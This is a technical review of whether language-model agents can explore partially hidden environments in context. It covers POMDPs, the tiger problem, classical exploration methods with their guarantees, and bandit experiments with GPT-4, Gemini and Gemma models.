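# Can large language models explore a partially hidden state space in context?

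## What does it mean to explore a hidden state space in context?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. It can also act in a game, a maze or a piece of software by reading a description of the situation, writing a command, and reading the result. Exploration in context is what the model does when its surroundings are new and partly hidden, so that it has to learn about them by acting and can keep what it learns only in the text it reads at the next step. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn by trial and error from rewards, and from the older theory of decisions under uncertainty.

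### A language model as an agent

In this setting, an agent is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result. The model only turns text into text, so other software handles the rest. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes this process as a chain. One piece of code turns the history of actions and observations into a string, the model continues the string, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation, or uses a default if the output makes no sense. When the history grows longer than the model can read, the software drops part of it or substitutes a summary. Agent builders call this software the harness. It controls what text the model receives, what history is kept and which tools are available, so a test result always depends on both the model and the harness.

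The context is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action: the instructions, the latest observation, and as much of the record of earlier moves as the harness keeps. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer or act. The harness also determines whether the thoughts from one move are still in the context at the next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried leaving them in for an agent that kept retracing its steps in a maze, but this did not help.

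### Learning with the weights fixed

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns rewards (numbers that score what happened), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as learning in which the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, depends on the context as well as the current state, and performance improves as the context accumulates relevant experience. The context can span several episodes, which are complete runs of the task, so an agent that fell into a pit in its first episode can read about the pit in its second.

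The survey traces the name to a 2023 paper by Laskin and colleagues, and much of the later research trained networks specifically to do this. Most general-purpose language models have had no such training, so it is less obvious that they can do it. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn classification tasks from rewards alone, though the process was unstable and the models reasoned poorly about their errors. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler procedure. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward. The harness then adds the attempt and its reward to the next prompt, with an instruction to try something different or to build on the best attempts so far. Performance on puzzles, writing tasks and simulated science experiments improved from round to round, and it was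 worse when the researchers left out the rewards.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that rewards cause much of the improvement. They ran the same kind of loop with the scores flipped, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, with random scores, and with no scores. The improvement curves hardly changed. In a further test with six models and a fixed set of past attempts, 14 of 360 pairings of model and task improved in a way that depended on true rewards, 133 improved without depending on them, and 213 did not improve. Seeing past attempts did reliably lead models to copy them. When one model was shown ten earlier programs without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%, and the tendency to copy was stronger for the worst program than for the best.

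It is not clear how far this carries over to exploration. The models were small or mid-range, and most of the tasks were coding problems, where a failed attempt contains a good deal of evidence about its faults regardless of its score. An agent choosing between two identical levers can learn which is better only from the rewards. It therefore seems safest to use "in-context reinforcement learning" for the behaviour of improving from recorded actions and rewards, and to leave open whether anything inside the model resembles a reinforcement learning algorithm. The copying matters more here than the label, because an agent that repeats whatever is in its record is not exploring.

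### States, rewards and bandits

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the environment can be in (the state space);
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
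- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a grid maze, the state is the agent's square and the actions are the four directions. An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, though it may be unsure what its action will do. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

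The bandit is the case where the state never changes. The name comes from slot machines: the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown average payouts. Small as it is, the problem already contains the central dilemma, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts as a choice between the arm with the best average so far and the arm about which the agent is most uncertain. Picking the first is exploitation, getting the most reward from what is already known. Picking the second is exploration, acting to gain information that improves later decisions at some cost now. (In work on training, "exploration" also names the variety of answers a model samples during reinforcement learning, as in Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues' *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), which is a different question.)

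Regret measures how well an agent handles the dilemma. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the difference between the expected reward of the agent's policy and that of a reference policy, usually the best possible one. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5. Over a hundred pulls, the best policy has an expected reward of 70 and an agent that divides its pulls evenly has 60, so its regret is 10. Work on mazes splits regret into the part due to rewards the agent never found and the part due to rewards it found but failed to use.

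Exploring gets harder once states change, because the agent may need many moves to reach something it hasn't tried. An agent can pull any arm of a bandit in one move, but the unexplored corridor of a maze may be twenty moves away, and the agent has to make every one of them in the right direction before it learns anything.

### Belief, and what information is worth

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two parts to the MDP: a set of observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives the observation but never the state. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot in an office building that mistakes corridors for corners, and may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot reacts only to its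 latest observation, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs memory to act differently in those places.

The best form of memory, in theory, is a belief: a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule says how to revise it. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

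The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, the factor O gives more weight to states that were likely to produce this observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the hidden state, so an agent that had it could discard the history.

The usual illustration is the tiger problem. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The reward is 10 for opening the other door and −100 for opening the tiger's. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second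 growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and the expected reward to about 6.7.

| Lead of one side over the other, in growls heard | Belief in that side | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

As the second row shows, neither door is worth opening after one growl, so an agent that could listen only once would lose 1 unit of reward for nothing. The first listen is worthwhile only because a second may follow, and an agent that judges each listen by its immediate benefit will miss this.

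In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the tiger moves at random after each opening and the game continues. The best long-run rule is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. This takes about 2.7 listens on average and earns a net reward of roughly 4 per round. Waiting for a lead of three would earn about 5.2 per round but take 4.2 listens, and the agent does better to spend the extra time on the next pair of doors. (If the game ended with the first door and time didn't matter, three would be the better rule.) If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. How much to explore thus depends on the penalty for each observation, how reliable observations are, the stakes, and what else the agent could do with the time.

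Chattopadhayay and Halder gave this problem to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After a single reading, it opened a door on the first turn in all 40 episodes, which is the bet with an expected score of −6.5. It was right 80% of the time and averaged −12. Asking it to keep a belief in words made no difference. When separate code computed the exact Bayesian belief and showed the model only that, it listened 1.45 more times on average before opening and chose correctly in 95% of episodes. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, because a further 25 episodes with the same set-up gave 84%, but the model again listened before opening. In the original episodes, GPT-4o did not work out that its evidence was too weak to act on. Forgetting cannot explain this failure, because there was only one reading to remember.

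The same paper also gives a more general reason to expect language models to have trouble. Hearing growls from the left, the right, and the left again leaves an agent with the same belief as hearing a single growl from the left, so it should act the same way in both cases. But a language model reads a different text in each case, and nothing forces it to treat them alike. The paper's tiger runs produced no suitable pairs of histories to compare, so this argument remains untested for the tiger problem.

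### Three ways of being hidden

The tiger is hidden in a particular sense, and the word covers at least two others.

Sometimes the hidden part of the state space is a place the agent has not visited yet. For example, an agent can see the far end of a corridor by walking there, and it needs only one visit to learn what is there.

Sometimes the hidden part of the state is a fact that the agent's observations cannot fully settle. In the tiger problem, as *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, no amount of listening locates the tiger with certainty. More observations help, but with diminishing returns, and the agent has to decide when to stop.

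Sometimes the hidden part is a rule or a goal that nobody has stated. The agent may see the whole board and still not know what a red tile does or what counts as winning. To find out, it has to try actions whose outcomes would differ under different rules, because moving around and looking harder are not enough.

Murphy treats uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the model of the world as separate problems, and most methods are designed mainly for one or the other. The two can be merged formally by treating the unknown rule as part of the hidden state. An environment with unstated rules then becomes a POMDP too, which some authors call an epistemic POMDP. *Learning is planning* (2012) describes a similar construction in which each "state" pairs the real state with the whole history so far. The number of such states grows exponentially with the length of the history, so even a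 very small environment soon becomes unmanageable.

Many tests that researchers describe as partially hidden are unknown but deterministic environments with no noise. The same move from the same place always has the same effect, and whatever the agent has seen stays true. In the maze that Arghal and colleagues used, for example, fog covers the grid, the agent sees up to three squares around itself unless a wall blocks the view, and a revealed square stays revealed. They correctly formalise it as a POMDP, but every probability in its observation function is 0 or 1. Updating a belief with Bayes' rule then only means crossing out the maps that conflict with what the agent has seen, and a list of unvisited squares can largely replace the belief.

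This changes how a failure can be interpreted. In the tiger problem, an agent may reason well and still open the tiger's door because its observations are noisy. In the fog maze, GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier reasoning model at the time of testing, revisited squares for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning focused on the current square and rarely mentioned its past moves. These observations come from early trials reported without counts, so they are little evidence of how often such mistakes happen. But noise can't explain the mistakes, because the maze had none, and the information the model needed was already in its context.

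## How do classical methods explore, and what can they guarantee?

The model in the fog maze walked into dead ends it had already seen. To judge how bad that is, we need to know how well simpler methods perform with the same information or less. The methods in this section come from graph theory, statistics and reinforcement learning, and most are decades old. Each has a definite rule and memory requirement, and most have a theorem about their performance.

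### Random walks and a corridor of 25 rooms

A random walk chooses among the available passages with equal probability at each step and keeps no record of where it has been. On any finite map with two-way passages and no cut-off parts, it will eventually visit every room, but how long that takes is uncertain.

In a corridor of 25 rooms in a row, an explorer that starts at one end and always goes through the untried door reaches the last room in 24 moves. A random walk takes 576 moves on average, and *Random Walks on Graphs* (Lovász, 1993) gives the derivation. Getting from the first room to the second takes 1 move. Getting from the second to the third for the first time takes 3 on average, because half the time the walk goes back and has to return. Each new room takes two more moves on average than the one before, up to 47 for the last, and these 24 odd numbers add up to 24², or 576.

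On average, the walk takes 144 moves to reach the first twelve new rooms and 432 to reach the other twelve, because it spends more and more of its time in rooms it has already visited. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 470 moves.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the map, as similar calculations for other arrangements of 25 rooms show.

| Arrangement of 25 rooms | Systematic explorer | Random choice, on average |
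|---|---|---|
| Corridor, entered at one end | 24 moves | 576 |
| Corridor, entered in the middle | 36 | 720 |
| Corridor, entered at one end, with a choice of four directions and walls that block | 24 | 1,200 |
| Every room connected to every other | 24 | about 91 |
| Corridor where each room has one action that leads on and one that leads back to the start | at most 324 | about 33.5 million |

In the third row, the random explorer wastes moves on walls, which alone doubles the number, so a test has to specify which kind of random player it uses. In the last row, the explorer doesn't know in advance which action is which, but it can try each wrong action once and remember the result, whereas a random player has to get 24 coin flips right in succession.

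Lovász also shows that on a map of n rooms with two-way passages, the average time to visit every room is at least roughly n ln n and at most roughly (4/27)n³. The slow maps have a long corridor leading off a large cluster of interconnected rooms, and the walk takes long because it keeps returning to the cluster. With one-way passages no such limit holds, and the time can grow exponentially, as in the last row of the table.

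### Systematic search of an unknown map

Depth-first search follows an untried passage whenever the current room has one, and otherwise goes back the way it came until it finds a room that does. Albers and Henzinger (2000) state in *Exploring Unknown Environments* that depth-first search explores all of an unknown connected map with m two-way passages in at most 2m moves. The explorer crosses each passage at most twice, once when it first tries it and once when it backs out. A maze of 25 rooms without loops has 24 passages, so 48 moves are always enough.

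The theorem assumes some memory. In the version that Panaite and Pelc (1999) analyse in *Exploring Unknown Undirected Graphs*, the explorer draws a map as it goes, recognises a room when it returns, and can count the untried passages there. A language model whose harness keeps the full history has the information needed to do this in its context, provided the observations identify the rooms.

Less memory is sometimes enough. Argote-Gerald, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Design for One, Deploy for Many*, point out that in a maze without loops, following one wall amounts to depth-first search and needs only a fixed amount of memory. In mazes with loops, Trémaux's algorithm needs only marks at the entrances to passages. They also warn that breadth-first search, which visits the nearest rooms first, can be slow for a robot. A program can jump between branches of a map in its memory, but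 a robot has to walk back each time, so in the worst case its number of moves grows with the square of the number of rooms. That growth rate is no better than the average for a random walk in such a maze.

After a dead end, frontier exploration sends the explorer to the nearest point on the boundary between the seen and unseen parts of its map. This is often better than going back to the most recent untried passage, but Panaite and Pelc, who study the same idea on graphs under the name "Greedy", built maps on which it does badly. On these maps, the explorer keeps finding small unexplored spots along a road that are slightly closer than the larger unexplored part behind it, so it walks the whole road many times. Their own algorithm follows a plan for where to resume, and on every map its repeat crossings total at most three times the number of rooms.

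When passages have different lengths, the natural benchmark for a route is the shortest tour that someone with a complete map could take. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (2026) gives the known result that always going to the nearest unvisited place can, in the worst case, produce a route longer than the best tour by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of places. *A Sublogarithmic Competitive Algorithm for Online Graph Exploration* (Klimm, 2026) presents a method whose factor grows slightly more slowly. *A lower bound of 4 for online graph exploration* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee a factor below 4. It describes the central open question as whether any method can guarantee a fixed factor. Even a perfect explorer of an unknown map must therefore sometimes walk several times as far as someone with the map, so not all of a model's extra steps are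 mistakes.

These guarantees depend on being able to go back. Albers and Henzinger show that when some passages are one-way, depth-first, breadth-first and nearest-first search can all need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the imbalance between ways in and ways out. The guarantees also depend on the environment staying the same. In *ForagerSim*, Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional robotics system, which builds a map and plans on it, with trained neural networks in simulated worlds. The map-based system did well in complicated layouts but had difficulty when obstacles moved.

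### Epsilon-greedy and the upper confidence bound

A bandit problem has no map to search, and one pull reveals little about an arm's average payout because payouts are random. In the earlier example, the two arms pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.5. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the best average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better arm pays nothing on its first pull and the worse arm pays 1. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 because it has already paid once, so the agent pulls the worse arm forever.

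Epsilon-greedy fixes this by having the agent pull a random arm with probability ε and the arm with the best average otherwise. The agent remembers a count and an average for each arm. If ε stays at 0.1, the agent will eventually identify the better arm but will still pull the worse one 5% of the time. It therefore loses about 1 unit of reward per hundred pulls, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

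Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that the regret of ε-greedy grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the pull number. Setting this schedule requires knowing roughly how far apart the two best arms are in average reward. In their simulations on seven bandits, a well-tuned version was almost always the best method, but no one setting worked for all seven, and performance fell quickly with poor settings. A test that tunes ε on the same bandits it reports results for therefore makes ε-greedy look better than it would without that tuning.

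The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, needs no such tuning. After trying every arm once, the agent pulls the arm i with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t ÷ nᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the arm's average reward so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls. The square root is the width of a confidence interval, so the rule picks the arm that could plausibly be best. Suppose that after 100 pulls the agent has pulled one arm 80 times with an average of 0.70 and the other 20 times with an average of 0.50. The scores are 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, and the agent pulls the arm that looks worse, because it has less evidence about it.

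Auer and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of this rule after n pulls is at most

8 Σ (ln n ÷ Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's true average and the best arm's. An earlier theorem by Lai and Robbins shows that logarithmic growth is the best that any generally good rule can do. This is a strong result about the long run, but it guarantees nothing about a short test. With a gap of 0.2 the bound after 100 pulls is about 185, while an agent that pulled the worse arm every time would have a regret of 20. The guarantee only starts to rule anything out after roughly 1,500 pulls. For shorter tests, the useful comparison is with UCB's measured performance on the same bandit.

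### Bonuses for novelty

The UCB bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. Count-based novelty bonuses extend this idea to environments with states. The agent keeps a counter for every state or observation and adds a bonus such as 1/√(N+1) to its reward, where N is the number of earlier encounters. The first encounter earns a bonus of 1, the second 0.71, and the fourth 0.5. An agent that plans ahead with such a bonus will take a detour to reach an unseen room.

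Some methods of this kind have guarantees. UCRL2 plans as if every poorly known action were as good as the data allow. Its regret bound grows with the square root of time and is proportional to both the number of states and the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between. This guarantee is specific to UCRL2's construction and doesn't extend to arbitrary exploration bonuses.

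*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example of how an exploration bonus can fail. A machine has an alarm that will ring after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. The first shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches the display off. The second leaves the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows, so the agent keeps receiving observations but learns nothing from the display. If the bonus counts observations as described above, then over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the highest total bonus chooses the second mode. Rewarding the agent for observations that are hard to predict has the same effect.

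Their result concerns the best possible policy for each bonus, so better training would not remove the problem. It also shows that counting is safe in a fixed map without noise, where a new observation nearly always provides new information and the bonus therefore rewards useful exploration.

### Choosing the most informative action

Expected information gain measures the information itself. The uncertainty in a belief b is its entropy in bits, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), where s runs over the possible states or rules. The gain from an action is the present entropy minus the average entropy after seeing the result:

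gain(a) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) H(b′)

where b′ is the belief after observing o. The agent picks the action with the highest gain. It needs a list of all the possibilities it takes seriously, a probability for each, and a prediction of what each implies for every action.

Suppose eight candidate rules for a game are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. An action that splits them evenly, with one outcome under four of the rules and a different outcome under the other four, gains 1 bit. An action that tests a single rule, as an agent does when it tries its favourite guess first, gains about 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably eliminate only that rule and leave seven. Three even splits always identify the rule, while testing the rules one at a time takes 4.4 tries on average and sometimes seven.

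The rule ignores penalties. In the tiger problem it would open a door at once, because seeing what is behind it gives one bit of information, while listening for a growl gives only 0.39 bits. When the rule looks only one action ahead, it also gives no credit for steps that merely lead to an informative place, such as fetching a key. For the far-sighted version, Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, then a policy that collects strictly better evidence than another also has a higher undiscounted total of information gained. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that looks only one action ahead.

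### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling needs less computation. For bandits, the method goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and many authors call it Thompson sampling. The agent draws one plausible set of average payouts from its current belief and pulls the arm that would be best if the draw were true. Draws for an arm with little evidence vary widely, so that arm sometimes has the highest drawn payout and is pulled again. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and the agent explores less, without a preset schedule.

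*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) extended this to environments with states. For each state and action, the agent keeps counts of where the action led and totals of the rewards. At the start of each episode, it draws one complete environment that fits these records, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates its belief about the environment.

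Strens argues that keeping one hypothesis for the whole episode matters a great deal, because exploration then stays consistent over time. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of the 25-room corridor, with a prize equally likely to be at either end and visible only from the end room itself. If the agent draws "left" and keeps that hypothesis, it reaches an end in 12 moves. If it draws a new hypothesis at every move, each draw is a coin flip, because the agent learns nothing on the way. It therefore follows a random walk and needs 144 moves on average to reach an end.

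Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied a guarantee. For S states, A actions, episodes of length τ and T steps in total, the expected regret is of order

τS √(AT log(SAT))

Since this grows roughly with the square root of T, the average regret per step goes to zero. They also tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of six states where attempts to swim right, against the current, often fail. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one, so an agent that stops exploring too early stays at the left end. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69 and UCRL2 about 1,260. Without episodes, the figures were 106 and 3,640.

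Goo and Hong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the unmodified method achieves a regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, over K episodes of length H. For large K, this is the best rate any method can guarantee, and earlier bounds for the unmodified method had not reached it. The result holds for every prior, but the regret is averaged over environments drawn from that prior, and the proof assumes exact beliefs and exact planning.

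Even so, Osband and colleagues note that posterior sampling is not optimal. The agent plans as if the sampled environment were the true one, so it never takes an action whose only value is information, such as listening for the tiger.

### The Bayes-optimal policy

The Bayes-optimal policy listens as long as listening increases its expected reward. It treats the belief as part of the state and plans through to the end, accounting for what each action could reveal, how the belief would change, and which action would then be best. By construction, no other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior. The optimal policy has to remember only the current situation and the belief.

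Planning is the difficult part. For two arms that either give a reward or don't, with independent priors, the belief depends on four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. After 100 pulls there are 176,851 possible combinations, and a computer can work backwards through them. The random environments in Osband and colleagues' simulations have 10 states and 5 actions. In an unknown environment of that size, each step has 50 possible combinations of action and next state, so 20 steps have about 10³⁴ possible histories. Many of these histories lead to the same belief, but too many different beliefs remain for the calculation to be feasible.

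Arumugam and Griffiths note in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) that very few classes of problem avoid this exponential growth. The best-known exception is Gittins's solution for bandits with discounted rewards, which gives each arm a score that the agent can compute without looking at the other arms. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore an exact benchmark for bandits and small puzzles like the tiger, but for little else. It is also optimal only relative to its prior, so an agent with a bad prior can follow it exactly and still do poorly.

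### Matching the yardstick to what is hidden

If the hidden part is a set of places the agent hasn't visited, and nothing is noisy, depth-first or frontier exploration is the right comparison. The natural measure is how much of the space the agent covers in a given number of moves. Upper confidence bounds would add nothing, since one visit to a place leaves no uncertainty about it.

When noisy observations can't fully settle a fact, systematic search doesn't help, because visiting every option once leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. The baselines should then be UCB or Thompson sampling on bandits, and the exact Bayesian solution where the problem is small enough to compute it.

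A fair baseline is harder to find when the rules are unstated. One option is to treat the whole game as an unknown map and search it exhaustively, but a panel of 20 on–off switches has 2²⁰ states, over a million, and depth-first search would work through them one by one. An agent that guesses that each switch works independently can test all of them in 20 presses. Expected information gain can measure the value of such tests if someone supplies a list of candidate rules, but coming up with that list is much of the problem, and none of the methods in this section generates hypotheses. Osband and colleagues remark that learning without prior knowledge requires exhaustive experimentation in every state, and a language model might be expected to bring that knowledge. A good model ought therefore to beat the classical methods on this kind of problem, and it would be disappointing if it only matched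 an exhaustive search.

### Beating and losing to a random walk

An agent can beat a random walk without a map, beliefs or a plan. One that keeps going straight until it hits a wall covers the corridor in 24 moves. Musil and colleagues found that policies with no memory could easily solve the object search in the largest layout of a maze benchmark designed to test memory. On the two-armed bandit, the purely greedy agent also beats random choice on average, although it can lock onto the worse arm after two pulls. So an agent can score above random while ignoring nearly everything in its context. Comparing the agent with a systematic explorer is more informative. For example, an agent that takes 300 moves to cover the corridor is almost twice as fast as a random walk but uses more than twelve times as many moves as the task requires.

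Losing to a random walk is much more informative than beating one. Any agent could match a random walk, on average, by ignoring its observations and choosing at random. An agent that does reliably worse is choosing moves in a way that leads it back to where it has been, such as by favoring one direction, following a loop, or repeating earlier moves. A deterministic agent that reacts only to its latest observation can circle forever in a place that a random walk would eventually leave.

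An agent may cover less ground than a random walk for reasons other than poor exploration. Random walks in the corridor vary so much that a few runs prove little either way. The harness may be dropping the history or replacing garbled commands with a default move. The agent may also have found a modest reward and stayed to collect it, which may be sensible under its instructions. If a test rules out these explanations, the agent is doing worse with a record of its past moves than it could have done without one.

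## Do language models explore when the only unknown is which action pays best?

Every option in a bandit is one move away, so poor navigation can't explain a language model's bad result. Bandits therefore test exploration more or less on its own, with the upper confidence bound rule (UCB) and Thompson sampling as baselines.

### Five buttons

The experiments that shaped this line of research are now dated because they used models from 2023. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main task, the model chose among five buttons. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 presses, and some lasted 200 or 500. An easier version had four buttons and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

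The prompts varied in five ways, with two options for each, which gave 32 designs. A prompt described either buttons or online advertisements, and it either hinted at the need to balance exploration with exploitation or stayed neutral. It showed the history either as a raw list or as a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. It asked the model either to choose one button or to give a probability for each, and either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. Because GPT-4 was expensive to run, it was tested on the main task with ten of the possible combinations of prompt and settings, with ten runs each.

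The researchers looked for two kinds of failure. In a suffix failure, the agent never presses the best button again after some early point. They counted the runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half. More time wouldn't help such an agent, because it can only learn that the button is best by pressing it. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never uses what it has learned. To measure this, they multiplied the least-pressed button's share of presses by five, so a score of 1 means the agent pressed every button equally often.

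| Player, 100 presses | Runs with a suffix failure | Evenness | Median reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The reward score is scaled so that, on average, pressing only the worse buttons scores 0 and pressing only the best button scores 1. Pressing at random would score 0.2 on average.

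With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, raw list, answer only), GPT-4 had a suffix failure in five of ten runs, about as often as the greedy rule. But in almost half of the rounds it pressed a button that did not have the best average so far, so it wasn't simply playing greedily. Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures instead. Only one combination avoided both: the hint, the summarised history, and step-by-step reasoning with a reminder to reason at the end of the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 never avoided both.

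On the easier version, most of the GPT-4 combinations avoided suffix failures by playing almost greedily. Greedy play usually does well when the gap between arms is wide, so good results on an easy bandit are little evidence that a model explores.

### Why the rewards looked fine

The basic prompt scored 0.63 on reward, above UCB and well above the prompt that explored properly, so judging by reward alone would have led to the wrong choice.

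Noise is part of the reason. Over 100 presses, the best possible agent would average 60 rewards and the worst would average 40. Luck alone gives a single run a standard deviation of about 5 rewards, a quarter of that range, and there were only ten runs.

GPT-4's runs were also of two kinds. In some, it happened to settle on the best button early, and those runs did better than UCB because they used no presses to check the alternatives. In the rest, it hardly touched the best button. An agent that presses only the best button in half of its runs and only worse ones in the other half averages 50 rewards per hundred presses, and UCB's score of 0.55 corresponds to 51. The two look nearly the same over 100 presses, but after ten thousand presses the first agent would still average 50 per hundred, while UCB would get steadily closer to 60. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt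 to 500 presses, more than 60% of 20 runs ended in suffix failure and the reward fell far behind the baselines.

Over 200 presses and 40 runs, the successful prompt scored 0.54, below UCB at 0.70 and even greedy play at 0.60. It can still be called a success because only one run had a suffix failure and its preference for the best button was still growing, much as it does under Thompson sampling. That seems fair, but it depends on that growth continuing. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw list, about five of the 40 runs failed. The difference between one failure and five could easily be chance, so later work provides better evidence on summaries.

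### Handing the model its statistics

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, ran a larger set of bandits with 5 or 20 arms, using two small Gemma models and the mid-2024 models Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. They compared three ways of presenting the history: the raw list, the summary of counts and averages, and the two numbers that UCB computes for each arm, which are the average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. Given those two numbers, the model only has to add them for each arm and choose the arm with the largest total.

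The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model earned significantly more than a rival combination of model and method. Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate was 45.5% with the raw list, 60.0% with the summary and 59.6% with UCB's numbers. UCB itself reached 90.6%. Flash improved less, from 27.7% to 34.8% with the summary and 32.2% with UCB's numbers. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model got worse, falling from 10.5% to 5.3% with the summary and 4.1% with UCB's numbers.

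A summary helps a capable model, but bad arithmetic over a long list was only part of the problem. The cumulative share of UCB's choices that went to the best arm rose from 33% after 100 rounds to 65% after 1,000. Over the same period, Flash's share rose only from 9% to 11% with the summary and from 14% to 17% with UCB's own numbers, even though it had the sum it needed at every step.

Giving the model UCB's computed values helped more in contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on information shown before each choice. Here the arms were films, and the model saw a description of the viewer. A short table of averages cannot summarise such a history. Pro's win rate was 7.1% with the raw history and 64.3% with the computed values, compared with 96.4% for the matching version of UCB. However, a separate program calculated those values, and someone had to know which statistics to compute.

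### Greediness, copying, and not following one's own working

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, investigated what goes wrong in such runs. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with up to 20 arms and 50 rounds.

The most common failure was greediness, where a model settled on the best of the few arms it had tried. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, the larger models tried 45%. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten rounds.

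Some of this could be sensible, because 50 rounds leave little time to benefit from exploring 20 arms carefully. In that setting, the larger models had lower regret than UCB, which the researchers attribute to the short runs. The result with 10 arms is harder to justify.

Frequency bias is the tendency to choose whatever action appears most often in the context, regardless of its reward. To isolate it, Schmied and colleagues generated histories of random choices and then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, did so 14% of the time, mostly avoiding the bias, but it was greedy instead. Frequency bias resembles the copying of earlier attempts that Kwon and colleagues found, and the suggested cause is similar: training on text rewards continuing a pattern.

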